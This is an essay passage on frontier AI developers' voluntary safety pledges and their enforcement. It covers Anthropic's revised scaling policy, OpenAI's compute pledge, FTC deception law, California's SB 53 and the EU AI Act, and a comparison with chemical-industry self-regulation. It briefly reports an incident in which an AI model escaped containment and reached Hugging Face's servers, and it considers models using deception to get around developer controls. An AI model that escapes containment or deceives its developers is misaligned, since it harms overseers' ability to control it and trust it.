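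Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that "highly capable" is also a very high threshold. It means a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. For a model that could only help an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic instead promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its rivals do.

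Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its danger levels were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also doubted that any company could achieve the highest levels of protection alone.

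Competition is a real problem, but every developer can cite it as a reason not to pause. If three companies each refuse to pause because the other two might not, none of them will, even if all three consider the risk too high.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits high risk will attract less public scrutiny than breaking an explicit promise to pause would have. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own without adding anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't fulfil. They came to view the new version of the framework more favourably, partly because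 Anthropic now promises a report on its overall risk every three to six months.

The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments of 2024, which Anthropic had said its policy helped to satisfy. Signatories promised to stop when a model's risks are too high, with no exception for cases where competitors are careless. Anthropic could reply that it explained the change publicly, as signatories also agreed to do.

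Anthropic's main loss was trust. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked how far the company had broken its promises. Investors seem to have minded less, since Asianet Newsable called Anthropic's stock market flotation later that year a "blockbuster". In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification did not restore the promise.

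Anthropic had also missed a much smaller pledge. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that shorter intervals led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but outsiders could judge the explanation only because the original pledge had included a specific time limit.

### OpenAI's 20%

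In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems far more intelligent than humans. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. It folded the team's work into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never provided the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment.

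OpenAI's promise was ambiguous even though it included a number. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team would get 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. If OpenAI's total had doubled to 200 units within the year, 5 units would be only 2.5% of it. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, on the aggregator daily.dev, summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at 1–2%. That would be 2 to 4 of the 200 units, which is less than promised on either reading, though it could have been fairly close on the second.

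The reports of refused requests are therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the 20% figure is. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the hours of chip time the team received each quarter and the total that the 20% referred to.

The dispute came as OpenAI was losing many of its safety researchers. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including co-founder John Schulman. The missing computing power was probably not the only reason they left. OpenAI's August 2026 promise of more computing power for monitoring gives no figure, so even a small increase would fulfil it.

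### When does a promise become a legal claim?

A company takes on legal risk when it uses a voluntary promise to sell its product. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business conduct in the United States. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes the test as the commission (FTC) restated it in July 2026, in a proposed policy statement on AI. Deception has three elements:

1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out, or engages in some other practice.
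2. This is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company making a factual claim must also have a reasonable basis for it at the time. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, notes that the FTC has warned AI companies against making unsubstantiated claims about their products.

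If a developer advertises a model as "externally red-teamed before release" but no outsider tested it, the claim is false. It is also material, because a bank choosing between two models would probably care about it.

A harder case would be a developer that let outsiders attack an early version for thirty minutes, then changed the safeguards before release. The advertisement would be literally true, but customers might reasonably conclude from it that somebody had seriously tested the product on sale. The FTC would want evidence of what customers understood. In an earlier inquiry into OpenAI, it asked for the company's advertisements, public statements, and research on how consumers understood its products.

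The advertisement could also mislead by leaving out what the test found. If the outside testers found a jailbreak that gave working help with cyberattacks, and the developer released the model without fixing it, the advertisement would reassure customers when the test result should worry them. But if a thorough test found nothing and an attacker later succeeded, the developer would not have deceived customers, because it claimed only that outsiders had tested the model.

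Promises about the future are harder to challenge under deception law. A company that sincerely promises to red-team its next model, then changes its mind and says so, has not obviously misled anyone. Companies therefore have good reason to withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did, instead of leaving it on their website and ignoring it. A claim over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge could also fail on materiality, since few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates computing power.

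The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

Promises can gain legal force in other ways too. A customer can write a testing requirement into a contract and sue if the developer ignores it. A publicly traded company may face a lawsuit if it misleads shareholders about its safety testing.

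### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigators are looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

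Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in mid-October that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The FTC could use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. Axios' source expected the FTC to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

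These demands gather evidence and do not mean that either company broke the law. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The case also may not depend on the pledges at all. Harm to another company's servers, such as Hugging Face's, does not automatically deceive consumers, and the FTC would still need to identify a misleading claim or argue that the conduct was unfair.

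States can bring their own cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that it had violated consumer protection laws.

### Promises that became law

Three laws now make some of the promises legal duties for the largest developers. The laws apply to models trained with very large amounts of computation, measured in arithmetic operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
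|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

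California's SB 53 comes closest to enforcing the old pledges directly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can therefore act without first showing that the violation would have mattered to a consumer.

SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and explain the change within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would have been lawful on those terms. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate SB 53.

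SB 53's reporting duty also has a gap, because most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would probably have to be reported only if the model had used deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A court case could still embarrass the developer, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Both may matter more than the fine to a company that fears bad publicity.

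None of this guarantees that an outsider will check the company's account. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits from 2028. California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The White House Accord has no such rules for its auditors.

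The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). It would turn the promise that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September into a duty for their competitors too. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find. Her point applies to METR's work at Anthropic.

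### Europe's voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

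That chapter covers models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, generally those above the threshold in the table. Signatories must test such a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. A developer relying on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. These requirements are more exact than the White House promise of "external red-teaming", but they set no minimum number of hours or pass level.

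A signatory must state which attackers its security is intended to stop, and these must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. That corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. The chapter also sets deadlines for the Act's loose duty to report serious incidents. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's weights.

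Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These rules still apply to a company that leaves the Code, so Meta has to comply with them and show by some other means that its measures are adequate.

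This arrangement addresses a weakness of American pledges, that a company can drop a promise and owe nobody anything. It may do less for containment, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. It is doubtful how far it would apply to a research model that a developer never meant to release, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident.

### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

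The chemical industry offers evidence on how companies behave when nobody punishes a broken promise. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, public opinion turned against the industry. Its American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their environmental, health and safety practices. At first the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

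King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so they had data from 1987 to 1996 on companies inside and outside the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They accounted for size because a large factory may emit more than a small one simply because it produces more.

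King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. Members seemed to improve more slowly than other companies. They also tended to be dirtier than others in their industry, so membership was a poor sign of good performance. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

A later paper, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), explains why such programmes struggle. When one company causes a disaster, the public may blame the whole industry. Each company therefore gains from its rivals' caution but bears the full cost of its own, and can be tempted to join for the programme's good name while spending as little as possible. AI developers face a similar temptation, because a well-publicised escape by one company's model could bring strict rules for all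 of them, including the careful ones.

Emissions also fell at companies outside Responsible Care. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the whole industry had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Someone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the programme for the decline. Someone who looks only at AI developers' falling attack success rates could make the same mistake by crediting their pledges.

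The comparison with AI has limits. Responsible Care had well over a hundred member companies, many unknown to the public, while there are only a few frontier AI developers and journalists watch them closely. A broken promise is therefore more likely to damage the company that broke it. Emissions are also continuous and measurable, whereas the worst AI accidents would be rare, so a careless developer could look safe for years. And the chemical companies had to report their emissions by law, while the public has no comparable figures for escapes or jailbreaks. This should make it easier for AI developers to make pledges and not keep them.

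By 2002 the industry had added to Responsible Care a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted by the Duke Chronicle. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care fulfil its promise. He argues that effective programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. On that view, the embedded evaluators of 2026 are an improvement on the pledges of 2023, but they still need to be backed by outside pressure or the threat of regulation.

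### Why make pledges at all?

One reason to use pledges is that they can take effect sooner than laws. The first White House commitments applied as soon as companies made them in July 2023, while SB 53 took effect almost two and a half years later. Without pledges, developers would have made no public promises about red-teaming or model weights during that period of very rapid progress.

Pledges are also easier to correct than laws. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance, and the company replaced them after a year because fixed tests could miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones. A legislature would probably have taken longer. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could likewise miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computation.

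A pledge can also change how a company works. Anthropic says its policy made safeguards a requirement for launching new models, and that it built better filters for biological and chemical weapons to comply. It began using the full set of protections in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it fits AISI's finding that safeguards improved most against biological misuse.

The best argument for pledges may be that lawmakers can copy them. Williams and Freund describe the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. By the time California required large developers to publish frameworks, several had already written one and continued to release models, which made it much harder for the rest to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

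Lawmakers can copy the weaknesses of voluntary pledges. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company with a demanding framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. This gives every developer a reason to promise less. A legal minimum level of protection would reduce this incentive, because a vague framework would no longer be enough to comply.
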